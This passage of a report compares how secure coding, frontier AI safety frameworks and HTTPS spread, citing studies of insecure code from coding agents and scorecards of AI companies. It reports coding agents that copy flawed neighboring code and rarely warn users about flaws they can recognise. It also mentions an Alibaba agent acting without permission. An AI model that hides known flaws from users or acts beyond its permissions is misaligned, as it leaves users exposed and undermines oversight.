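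The effects of the liability directive will take longer to appear. A victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and appeals can take several more. Insurers may react sooner, because they must price the risk before any court rules. An insurer that charged less for products written in memory-safe languages would give their makers a financial reason to use those languages.

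## Code written by AI models

Courses, mandates and laws all try to change what programmers do, but programmers write a shrinking share of code themselves. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's own figure that agents generate 75 percent of its new code. It also cites a 2026 survey in which 68 percent of more than 15,000 professional developers used such agents every day. A coding agent is a language model with tools to search a project, edit files and run the result.

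When one programmer joins strings to build a database query, the mistake affects that person's programs. If a popular model does this by default, the mistake can appear in the code of everyone who uses the model, including people who have never heard of SQL. The few companies that train these models could also correct the mistake for all their users at once, much as framework designers did with safe defaults.

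### How old habits get into a model

A model learns to write code by predicting how existing code continues. Much of that code comes from public sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, and nobody has selected it for security, as Glas, Nirschl and colleagues point out in *Insecure by design?* The model tends to produce the most likely continuation, which need not be the best one. For example, in 2021 GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, often suggested using MD5 to store passwords, which programmers once considered acceptable and abandoned projects still do. Some of the freelancers in the Bonn experiment used MD5 for much the same reason.

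The code already in a file also affects how secure the model's additions are. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, asked Copilot to complete a function that removes an email address from a database. Of 25 completions, 6 were open to SQL injection. When the researchers put a safe database function above the gap, none of 18 completions were vulnerable, but when they put an unsafe one there, 17 of 18 were.

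The company that trains the model can correct such habits with further training, the user can ask for secure code, and a separate program can check the output. Automatic checks can miss many flaws. In the study that introduced SecurityEval, an early test of generated code, the static analysis tool CodeQL found the targeted flaw in 18 percent of Copilot's samples, while manual review found it in 74 percent. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek et al., 2026) cites this result as a reason to run generated programs against attacks instead of searching their text for suspicious patterns.

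### The first studies of coding assistants

Pearce's team wrote 89 unfinished programs, each with an obvious opportunity for a serious mistake, and let Copilot complete them. About 40 percent of the 1,689 completed programs were vulnerable. The team chose the tasks because they were risky, so the figure is weak evidence about everyday code. Adding the words "in a secure manner" to a database task didn't help. Vulnerable completions rose from 6 to 10 out of 25, a difference that could easily be chance.

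The figure was somewhat lower in real projects. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) found security problems in 24.5 percent of Copilot's JavaScript snippets, according to *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025). A 2023 replication found that the insecure share of Copilot's suggestions had fallen from about 37 to 27 percent, as *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports.

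None of these studies compared people who had an assistant with people who didn't. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model, while the other 14 had only the web. On the SQL task, 12 of the 33 people with the assistant (36 percent) wrote code open to injection, compared with 1 of the 14 without it (7 percent).

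The assistant group did worse on four of the five tasks, but the combined effect, adjusted for experience, just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). In another experiment, Sandoval and colleagues found that people who wrote C with an assistant produced only about 10 percent more security bugs. The evidence that assistants made people's code worse was therefore suggestive at best.

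Perry and colleagues' findings on confidence are more worrying. People with the assistant rated their answers as more secure on every task than people without it did. Among those with the assistant, people who wrote insecure code trusted it more than people who wrote secure code. One student said of a doubtful detail, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now". Those early assistants are long out of date, but the temptation to trust an assistant without testing its code has probably grown as the code has become more likely to work.

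### Whether newer models write safer code

Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven companies on 119 short programming tasks, with 100 attempts at each. The prompts didn't mention security. They ran every program twice, once to see whether it worked and once against an input designed to trigger a particular flaw. The table gives the share of all attempts that worked but failed the security test. The 2026 figures come directly from the study, and the earlier ones are derived from the changes it estimates.

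| Company's main model | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol) | about 30% | about 10% | 13% |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro) | about 31% | about 24% | 28% |

The apparent stagnation in Google's row is partly an effect of the measure, which counts insecure programs only if they work. Gemini 1.5 Pro produced working code in 69 percent of attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 94 percent, so the newer model had more programs that could be counted as insecure. Among the programs that worked, the insecure share fell from about 45 to 30 percent. In all seven families, the newest main model wrote working, secure code more often than the first one did. The study included no Claude models.

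The models differed widely on particular flaws, which the averages don't show. OpenAI's main model no longer produced any XSS on these tasks, while Alibaba's Qwen models produced it almost every time. Nearly all the models copied users' text into logs without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge entries. Some flaws came back in GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheaper model, which was less secure than its predecessor in most of the categories the researchers examined closely.

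Sometimes a more capable program had a new flaw. Older models had written a plain text search, while the newest models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote programs that let the user supply a search pattern. An attacker can choose a pattern that takes the computer an extremely long time to process.

Safe defaults help models as well as people. One group of tasks involved checking the signature on a digital pass. Among working programs, 73 percent of those in Go were insecure, compared with 4 percent of those in Python. The usual Python library will not read the pass until the program specifies which signature method it accepts, so nearly all the Python programs specified it.

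The results are much worse on larger projects. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports that more than 70 percent of the working code that agents wrote for real projects had exploitable flaws. "Vibe coding" means describing what a program should do and accepting the code largely unread. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading agents on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The agents produced working code on 74 to 91 percent of the tasks, but even the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and passed the security tests on only 25 percent. So at least 66 percent of each agent's working code failed the security tests.

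Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model was among the six and helped write the tests, though it ranked in the middle. A bigger concern is that every task came from code where human developers had left a vulnerability, and the team favored cases with large fixes in large projects. The original human code would have scored zero on these tasks, so a score of 25 percent can't show that agents are worse than people, though it does show that they often repeat people's mistakes.

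Agents almost never got a task right when its security depended on an unstated policy. The missing authorization check in the earlier invoice example is one such flaw.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) supports both the hopeful and the discouraging results. Across thirteen models, those that were better at programming had far fewer security problems per thousand lines. But general progress in programming has not been enough to make the code safe. On the tasks from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, the leading models still passed the security tests on far fewer tasks than the functional tests, a gap of 38 to 44 percentage points.

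### Copying the code next door

Pearce's observation about neighboring code still holds for much stronger models. Sun and colleagues took 20 places in real C and C++ projects known to have had a memory flaw, removed the code, and asked agents to write it again. Each task came in two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project mostly had the necessary safety check and one where it mostly lacked it.

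Across five models, the share of results that were both successful and secure was 35 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest difference. The table also gives that model's results when the researchers added a sentence telling it to follow security best practices.

| Similar code in the project | No mention of security | Told to follow best practices |
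|---|---|---|
| Mostly secure | 91% | 100% |
| Mostly insecure | 42% | 68% |

The same model had one of the best records on short, isolated tasks, which gave it no bad example to copy. One sentence helped a great deal, as it did with the Bonn freelancers, but it didn't undo the effect of the surrounding code. Telling agents to follow the project's existing style, a normal request, widened the gap between the two versions for every model.

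The experiment used a small sample of twenty places in five projects, and the researchers edited the surrounding code to create the two versions, whereas a typical project is more mixed. When they tested web applications that sat beside unrelated ones, agents had less reason to consult the neighboring code, and the difference between secure and insecure neighbors was only about 8 points.

Ignorance explains only part of the problem. When the researchers asked three agents to review their own vulnerable code for bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 70 percent of cases on average. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they cited similar, equally vulnerable code in 77 percent of cases. These explanations may not describe what produced the code, but they fit the experimental result. Without a request for review, the agents seldom warned the user. The highest warning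 rate was 12 percent, and three of the five models never gave a warning.

A secure coding norm, as defined at the start of this report, includes expecting others to follow the practice. These agents don't have the norm by that standard. A programmer who had it would notice the missing check in the nearby code and mention it.

### Models that find and repair flaws

The same abilities can remove vulnerabilities. In early 2025 the software engineering researcher Péter Hegedűs still thought models were of limited use for repairing complex security flaws in real software. He was one of the experts in Pasquale, Sabetta and colleagues (2025), *Challenges to Using Large Language Models in Code Generation and Repair*. That August DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and fix flaws without human help. The organizers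 had planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. The seven finalists together found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced repairs for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

The companies that build the models have also published results. In October 2025 Google DeepMind said its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, each reviewed by people. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 as high severity. The Firefox count is the stronger evidence, because an outside organization with no reason to overstate the model's ability confirmed the flaws.

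CodeMender also annotated a widely used image library so that the compiler inserts memory checks, which protect against a whole class of overflows. This could matter more than individual repairs. If agents can do it reliably, a company with an old C program gets a cheaper option than a rewrite.

Somebody still has to check the results. Marcelo d'Amorim argues in the same column as Hegedűs that reviewing a small patch may take more effort than writing it. False reports take time to check too. The maintainer of curl, a free program for transferring data, stopped paying for vulnerability reports in January 2026 after a flood of worthless ones written with AI. Mozilla has staff to sort good reports from bad, but most open-source projects don't. For now, finding flaws seems to be getting easier faster than fixing them, and more reports mean more work for teams that, as Veracode found, were already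 behind on repairs.

### Faster improvement or faster copying

An update to a model can spread a practice faster than any course, because every copy of the updated model follows the practice from the first day. In the roughly fifteen months between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the share of results from OpenAI's models that worked but were insecure fell by about two-thirds. The earlier rough estimate is that familiarity with secure development takes about thirty years to spread among programmers. The two figures measure different things, but no recorded training of programmers has produced change nearly as fast.

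The gain is also easier to lose. A company can unknowingly release a model that no longer follows a secure practice such as output encoding, whereas a whole profession wouldn't abandon that practice overnight. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to repeat their security tests whenever they change models. Asking a second model to check the first is also less likely to catch a weakness that nearly all models share, such as the one with log entries.

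Whether software as a whole gets safer depends on how much code people ship and how carefully anyone reviews it. The number of flaws that reach users is roughly:

```
flaws shipped = amount of code × flaws per unit × (1 − share caught in review)
```

In the example below, the amounts of code, the flaw rates and the first two review rates are invented. The 70 percent in the last row is the rate at which agents recognized their own flaws in Sun's experiment.

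| Situation | Code | Flaws per unit | Caught in review | Flaws shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write and review | 1 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Models write, people review less | 3 | 5 | 25% | 11.25 |
| Models write, then review their own work | 3 | 5 | 70% | 4.5 |

In the second row, the models make half as many mistakes as people did, but users still get more than twice as many flaws. A mandatory review brings the number below its starting level. The 70 percent is probably optimistic for ordinary use, because the study tested only code already known to be vulnerable. It also didn't measure how often agents raise false alarms about good code, and false alarms made programmers give up on earlier checkers. Still, a review step is easy to add, and the makers of coding agents could turn it on for everyone.

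The pessimistic reading is most convincing for old projects. Sun and colleagues warn that each copied flaw can become a model for the next one. They tested only a single step, so repeated copying is a prediction, but that step is well supported. It also weakens the case for leaving old code alone, as Google largely did in Android. A company that now uses an agent to keep adding C to an old C program has more reason to repair the old code first, since the agent may copy its flaws.

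## How fast AI safety practices have spread so far

Outsiders can track the adoption of several safety practices among the companies whose models now write so much code. A company can publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. It can run those tests before releasing a model and report the results in a system card, a document published with the model. It can also disclose incidents and let outsiders check its work.

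Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, quickly adopted published safety frameworks. Then the number of companies with frameworks stopped growing, and several companies weakened their commitments. A much larger group of researchers and firms train smaller models or build products on other developers' models. There is less evidence about this group, but it suggests patchier adoption.

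### Twelve frameworks in twenty-seven months

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve as of December 2025.

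Most of these frameworks call for stronger protections when a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. Anthropic's framework at the time, for example, set one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company tests its models for this ability and must add stronger protection against misuse and theft if a model has it. Most frameworks also describe when a company would halt a release, or even development, because it couldn't provide the required protection.

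The early growth was much faster than anything in the record of secure coding. Counting only the twenty companies that signed, the number with a framework rose from 1 in September 2023 to 12 in December 2025, a 28-fold increase in the ratio of companies with a framework to those without. On a logistic curve, that means going from 10 to 90 percent adoption in about three years, compared with a rough estimate of thirty years for familiarity with secure development. But a few people can write a framework in a few months, and the company then counts as having one even if nobody else there changes a habit.

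The same curve predicts about sixteen frameworks by September 2026. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version that month and still found only twelve developers with a framework. Companies that hadn't published one by December 2025 included Mistral, Inflection AI and Zhipu (now Z.ai), according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had summarized its existing rules without addressing severe risks separately, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

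Counting only companies that made the promise also makes the share look higher. Alibaba and DeepSeek train prominent models, but they aren't on METR's list of signatories and had no framework in mid-2026. Including them lowers the share from 60 to 55 percent.

### What the scorecards measure

Two regular scorecards rate how AI companies behave. Marks fell in the latest edition of each, partly because its method changed.

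*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The rise in 2024 came largely from a new procedure in which companies submitted reports and published information they had previously kept private. In 2025 the researchers made several indicators harder to meet and scored four companies for the first time. Those four averaged 21.5. Without them the overall average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

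Part of the remaining decline reflects a real drop in transparency. AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model in 2024, but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74 to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

This index is a poor measure of how well companies prepare for severe risks, because many of its questions concern training data, computing power and how people use the models. IBM scored 95 points, the highest in the index's history, without a framework for severe risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were in a middle group that averaged 36 points.

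The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more directly relevant to how fast AI safety practices have spread. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. It gave seven outside experts the evidence it had collected on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and averaged the experts' grades.

| Company | Published framework | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk testing | Quality of framework |
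|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | D | D+ | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | No | D | D− | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | D− | F | D− |
| xAI | Yes | D | F | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | No | – | F | F | F |

In December, Cumming (2025) announced the previous edition, which covered eight companies, in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. By the summer, four of them had a lower grade and only Meta had a higher one. The institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, so a lower grade doesn't necessarily mean that a company had become less careful in its testing. Two other indicators favor companies that cooperate with the institute or share its views. One records whether a company answered the institute's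 survey, which xAI had answered before but not this time. The other records whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

Still, the large differences are hard to attribute to subjective judgment alone. The reviewers found documented tests and outside testing partners at the top three companies, and almost nothing to assess at four others. The table also shows that a company can have a framework and still fail overall, as xAI did, or narrowly pass without one, as Z.ai and Alibaba did. The reviewers found nothing in xAI's framework that tied decisions about release to crossing a threshold.

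### Promises that became weaker

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, published in February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said the new version offered only "consideration" of a pause, depending on what competitors do, and argued that the retreat had undermined safety frameworks everywhere. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions, up to 3.4. In July, after most of these had appeared, the institute was still urging Anthropic to reverse the change.

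Other companies had also loosened their safety commitments. According to the reviewers, OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind has effectively voided its earlier commitments to pause, and Meta has backed away from its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

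There is a serious argument for such conditions, because a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival without making anyone safer. But when two companies each promise to pause if the other does, both can keep their word without ever pausing. The promises become useful only if one company pauses first or an outside body gets both to pause together.

This is relevant to whether the practice is a norm. Companies that watch their rivals before deciding how careful to be expect something of each other, but they don't treat the practice as binding when others abandon it.

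The pause pledges are the best-known case of a broader pattern. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven developers, commitment by commitment. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, who must act, what triggers the duty or how strong it is. In this table, "weakened" includes commitments that a company removed or moved to another document.

| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added |
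|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Across all twelve pairs, 75 percent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, a little under half of all changes weakened commitments, which is less alarming, especially for Meta. Neither percentage accounts for importance, so dropping a pledge to pause counts the same as dropping an item from a list.

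A small edit by Google DeepMind made one of its thresholds for automated AI research vaguer. The threshold had been a model that substantially accelerated progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 rates. The later version refers only to "historical rates". An outsider could have argued about whether progress had doubled, but would find it much harder to show that a company had crossed the new threshold. Google DeepMind's announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

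Companies often don't point out such changes. For the eight revisions that came with some explanation, the explanations didn't clearly identify 64 percent of material changes and gave no hint of 30 percent. They failed to clearly identify 70 percent of weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of strengthened ones. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments in version 3.0, but didn't mention that it had also stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

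The counts need some caution because Zhu was the only human who coded the changes, and he also wrote the codebook. He used Anthropic's Claude models for the first pass and for the checks on it, so Anthropic's models were helping to assess Anthropic's own promises. The models' codings agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker and less well on whether the company had announced the change. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty changes, the share of weakenings was somewhat lower but still well above half.

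### Events and laws in 2026

In the first half of 2026, some of the capabilities that safety frameworks were meant to catch arrived. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks for them, sometimes for under $50 a run. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and in June released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department used its export powers to order the company to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. The order shows that a government could stop a release quickly when it wanted to, under a law unrelated to safety frameworks. But it didn't keep such models unavailable for long, since Zhu was using Fable 5.1 for his research by September.

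The incidents on record include lawsuits against OpenAI and Google by families who blamed chatbots for suicides. Users also generated sexual images of real people, including children, with xAI's Grok. One of Alibaba's AI agents took actions without permission, and the institute's reviewers thought the company handled this properly.

Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause too. Unlike Bill Gates's 2002 order to Microsoft, the AI companies' proposals, as of July 2026, depended on several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms everyone could verify. The proposals didn't specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it was over.

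Legislators made part of the voluntary practice mandatory. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, little more than two years after the first framework. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and to send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has passed its own frontier AI law, SB 315. In the European Union, companies that sign a code of practice under the AI Act must send regulators each new version of their framework within five business days.

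California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. For comparison, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single lawsuit. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, because a promise to "consider" appropriate measures is much harder to break than a promise to halt at a measurable threshold.

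There's no sign yet that companies have responded to the law by promising less. In Zhu's data, 78 percent of changes to existing commitments weakened them in the three revisions completed before the law took effect, compared with 72 percent in the five completed afterwards. The duty to justify changes didn't make them easier to spot either. Companies failed to identify 60 percent of changes before the law and 67 percent after. With so few revisions, both differences could easily be chance.

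Security rules in other industries suggest what these laws lack. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The systems worked less well when they were weak in any of four areas: an institution with enough authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties. California has penalties, but it mostly lets each company write its own requirements.

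### Researchers and smaller firms

Outside the frontier companies, the easiest practice to count is the model card, a short description of what a model is for, how its makers tested it and where it fails. Many developers publish one when they share a model on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 of these cards and found that developers filled them in very unevenly, as Zhu notes. The sections on training were the most complete, while those on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact were among the emptiest. An outsider deciding whether to rely on a model most needs the sections on evaluation and limitations.

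Firms that build AI agents do somewhat better. Of 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), 15 came with a reference to a safety framework, while 10 had no safety framework documentation. Only 5 had no documented compliance with general business standards, such as those for information security. Corporate customers have long asked suppliers for certificates of compliance with such standards, which may be why this documentation is more common. The index covers prominent products, so the average agent is probably worse documented. Across the economy, more organizations are adopting responsible AI policies, but they are adopting AI itself faster, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

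In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring every paper to include a statement about the work's broader impact, including possible harm. The next year it replaced the statement with a checklist question about negative effects. A checklist takes less effort and is easier to enforce, but an author can answer it without much thought.

Attitudes toward AI safety are ahead of practice. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 70 percent thought safety research deserved higher priority than it was getting, compared with about half in 2016. Only around 15 percent of those invited took part, and people who care about the subject may have been more likely to reply. The question was also about what the field should do, and researchers, like programmers, may not act on that view in their own work.

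### What companies adopted in form and in substance

METR recorded whether twelve developers' frameworks contained certain elements. Stelling's team, at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the same developers' frameworks against 65 more demanding criteria. The two sets of criteria don't match exactly, but comparing the results shows the difference between mentioning a practice and committing to it.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Closest finding by Stelling and colleagues |
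|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 12 of 12 | Seven score zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior risk officer is zero |
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | All score below 25% on defining how much risk is acceptable |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Most use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause |

The overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The criteria come partly from aviation and nuclear power, which had decades to develop their methods, so low scores are unsurprising for frameworks that were at most about two years old. The median is more telling when compared with the 54 percent a company would score by copying its competitors' best existing commitment on each criterion. Lack of knowledge can't explain that gap. It was widest for governance, such as who decides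 and who audits, where companies could borrow from other industries without waiting for new research.

Both comparisons concern documents, and a company can be more careful than its framework requires. Testing for dangerous capabilities is the practice that companies most clearly carry out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do it regularly, test versions that don't refuse requests to try to find a model's full abilities, and publish results. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found large gaps. None of the nine companies had run a trial comparing how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the current flagship model. OpenAI, the only company to disclose how its external tests relate to internal use, said its staff had used the model broadly for a period before those tests were complete. Testing in that order protects the company from its own model less than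 it protects the public.

System cards have a similar weakness. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually report many evaluations but seldom give enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A model that has already seen the questions may look more capable than it is, so readers can't tell how far to trust the scores.

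Most outside evaluation of AI companies is shallow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments use only public information and products. When a company does allow deeper access, it usually negotiates a private contract and can influence what the evaluators examine, when they do it and what they publish. The paper proposes four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest, where evaluators still depend heavily on what the company tells them. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI companies and would gain from more demand for audits, but their description matches what the institute's reviewers found.

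Incident disclosure is the hardest practice to judge, because a company that reports nothing may have had no incidents or may have kept quiet about them. Employees who speak up are one of the few checks on such silence. By mid-2026, only two of the nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a policy to protect staff who report safety problems. The reviewers gave even these two scores near zero for how they would investigate a report.

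Publishing a safety framework is common among frontier developers and now compulsory for some. Three companies routinely test models before release. Independent audits and firm commitments to stop exist mainly on paper, and by the summer of 2026 the leading companies had weakened their original commitments to stop.

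## Where the comparison with AI safety holds and where it fails

Safety frameworks became common among frontier developers in about two years, so it may seem odd to expect AI safety norms to spread slowly. The worry concerns harder practices, such as independent audits and firm commitments to stop, and it rests on an argument from the history of secure coding:

1. Secure coding norms took decades to spread.
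2. The causes were general. Buyers can't see whether software is secure, other people bear much of the cost when it isn't, programmers learn little about security in their training, and old code stays in use.
3. The same causes are at work in AI development.

Therefore AI safety norms will take decades too.

This is a forecast from a single case, so the conclusion could be false even if all three statements are true. AI might have some other feature that makes safety norms spread faster or makes them less useful once they spread.

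Secure coding took decades to spread among programmers in general, though the rough estimate of thirty years depends on a guess about 2002. Google, however, greatly reduced memory errors in Android and XSS in its web applications within five to ten years, largely by changing the tools its programmers used. The slow pace applies to a profession in which millions of people in thousands of workplaces each have to learn a habit, and frontier AI development isn't organized like that.

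### How the web adopted encryption

HTTPS, another security practice, spread fast, which suggests that the causes of secure coding's slow adoption don't apply to all security practices. When a browser fetches a page over HTTP, the web's original protocol, anyone who controls the network between the browser and the site can read or alter the page. HTTPS encrypts the connection and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. To offer HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, which is a file in which an organization that browsers trust (a certificate authority) confirms that an encryption key belongs to that site.

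Netscape, an early browser maker, introduced HTTPS in 1994. In 2015, 55 to 70 percent of page loads still used plain HTTP, according to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019). In Google's Chrome browser, HTTPS rose from 30 to 45 percent of page loads in 2015 to 95 to 99 percent around 2020, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). The rise was slower in Mozilla's Firefox browser. The Firefox figures below come from BetaNews' *HTTPS now protects half of all web traffic* (2017).

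| Browser and period | Earlier share | Later share | Implied years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2015 to about 2020, low end of range | 30% | 95% | 6 |
| Chrome, 2015 to about 2020, high end of range | 45% | 99% | 5 |
| Firefox, October 2015 to February 2017 | 38% | 53% | 10 |

The last column uses the logistic formula that gave 25 to 41 years for familiarity with secure development. By either browser's figures, HTTPS spread several times faster. But the formula overstates the speed for Firefox, whose worldwide HTTPS share leveled off at around 80 percent, according to *10 years* (2025), a review by the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group. In the US the share is close to 95 percent.

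The percentages also depend on how one counts. In *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, Felt, Barnes and colleagues imagine two people who search on Google and read the same nine unencrypted results. One opens every result in a new tab, so only one of her ten page loads, the Google page, is encrypted. The other returns to Google after each result, so half of his page loads are encrypted. Even so, a rise from about a third to more than 90 percent is too large for such counting effects to explain.

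### What free certificates and browser warnings did

Before 2015, site owners had good reasons to put off adopting HTTPS. Aas and colleagues found that the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a single site. The owner also had to generate a key with obscure commands, prove control of the site, sometimes wait days for the certificate, and then configure the server. Installation alone often took more than an hour, and owners had to repeat the process every year or so. In 2013 only 45 percent of certificates on HTTPS servers were set up correctly.

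In December 2015, ISRG opened Let's Encrypt, a free and fully automatic certificate authority. Software on the server requests a certificate, proves that it controls the address, and renews the certificate before it expires. Its certificates last only 90 days, partly to make renewal by hand so tedious that owners automate it. Around 200 hosting companies built the service into their products. Customers of Wix, which lets people build websites without programming, got HTTPS even if they had never heard of it.

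The busiest sites mostly used certificate authorities other than Let's Encrypt, so free certificates explain only part of the rise in HTTPS. In September 2019, Let's Encrypt accounted for only 3.7 percent of new encrypted connections among people using the test version of Firefox. If its share of page loads was similar, it supplied about 3 of the roughly 40 percentage points that HTTPS gained in Firefox in five years. Its main direct contribution was to small sites, most of which had never had HTTPS before. In *A Note from our Executive Director*, Aas (2025) claims a leading role for the project but not all the credit.

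Popular sites moved the page-load figures because a few of them account for much of what people read. Mirian, Savage and Voelker (2018) point out in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* that HTTPS protected most page visits in 2018 because of a minority of popular sites. Among the pressures on those sites, Felt and colleagues mention revelations of surveillance and tampering, a slight advantage in Google's search ranking, browser features that work only over HTTPS, and a White House requirement for federal websites.

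Browser warnings came fairly late. Chromium Blog's *Here's to more HTTPS on the web!* (November 2016) reported that more than half of the pages loaded in Chrome already used HTTPS, and Chrome and Firefox began to warn people against typing passwords into HTTP pages only in early 2017. If the HTTPS share in Firefox had kept growing along the logistic curve from before the warnings, it would have reached about 82 percent in early 2020, close to the roughly 80 percent at which it settled. The Firefox figures therefore give no sign that warnings sped up adoption. The warnings may have kept adoption going when the remaining site owners were the hardest to persuade, but no experiment separated their effect from other causes.

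Then progress stalled. Thompson and colleagues contacted some of the companies that generated the most HTTP traffic, and concluded that for many of them the switch wasn't especially hard but "simply has not received attention". Google responded by changing a default. In October 2026, Chrome began asking all its users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026). Nearly 95 percent of desktop users see no such request in a given week. The change was practical only because most sites had already switched. In 2015, it would have interrupted people constantly, and many would have changed browsers.

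### The trouble with a single precedent

Netscape introduced HTTPS in 1994, and it took about twenty-six years to reach near-universal use in Chrome, around 2020. SQL injection had been public for twenty-six years when the agencies complained about it in 2024. People can use HTTPS as evidence that security practices spread slowly by counting from 1994, or quickly by counting from 2015.

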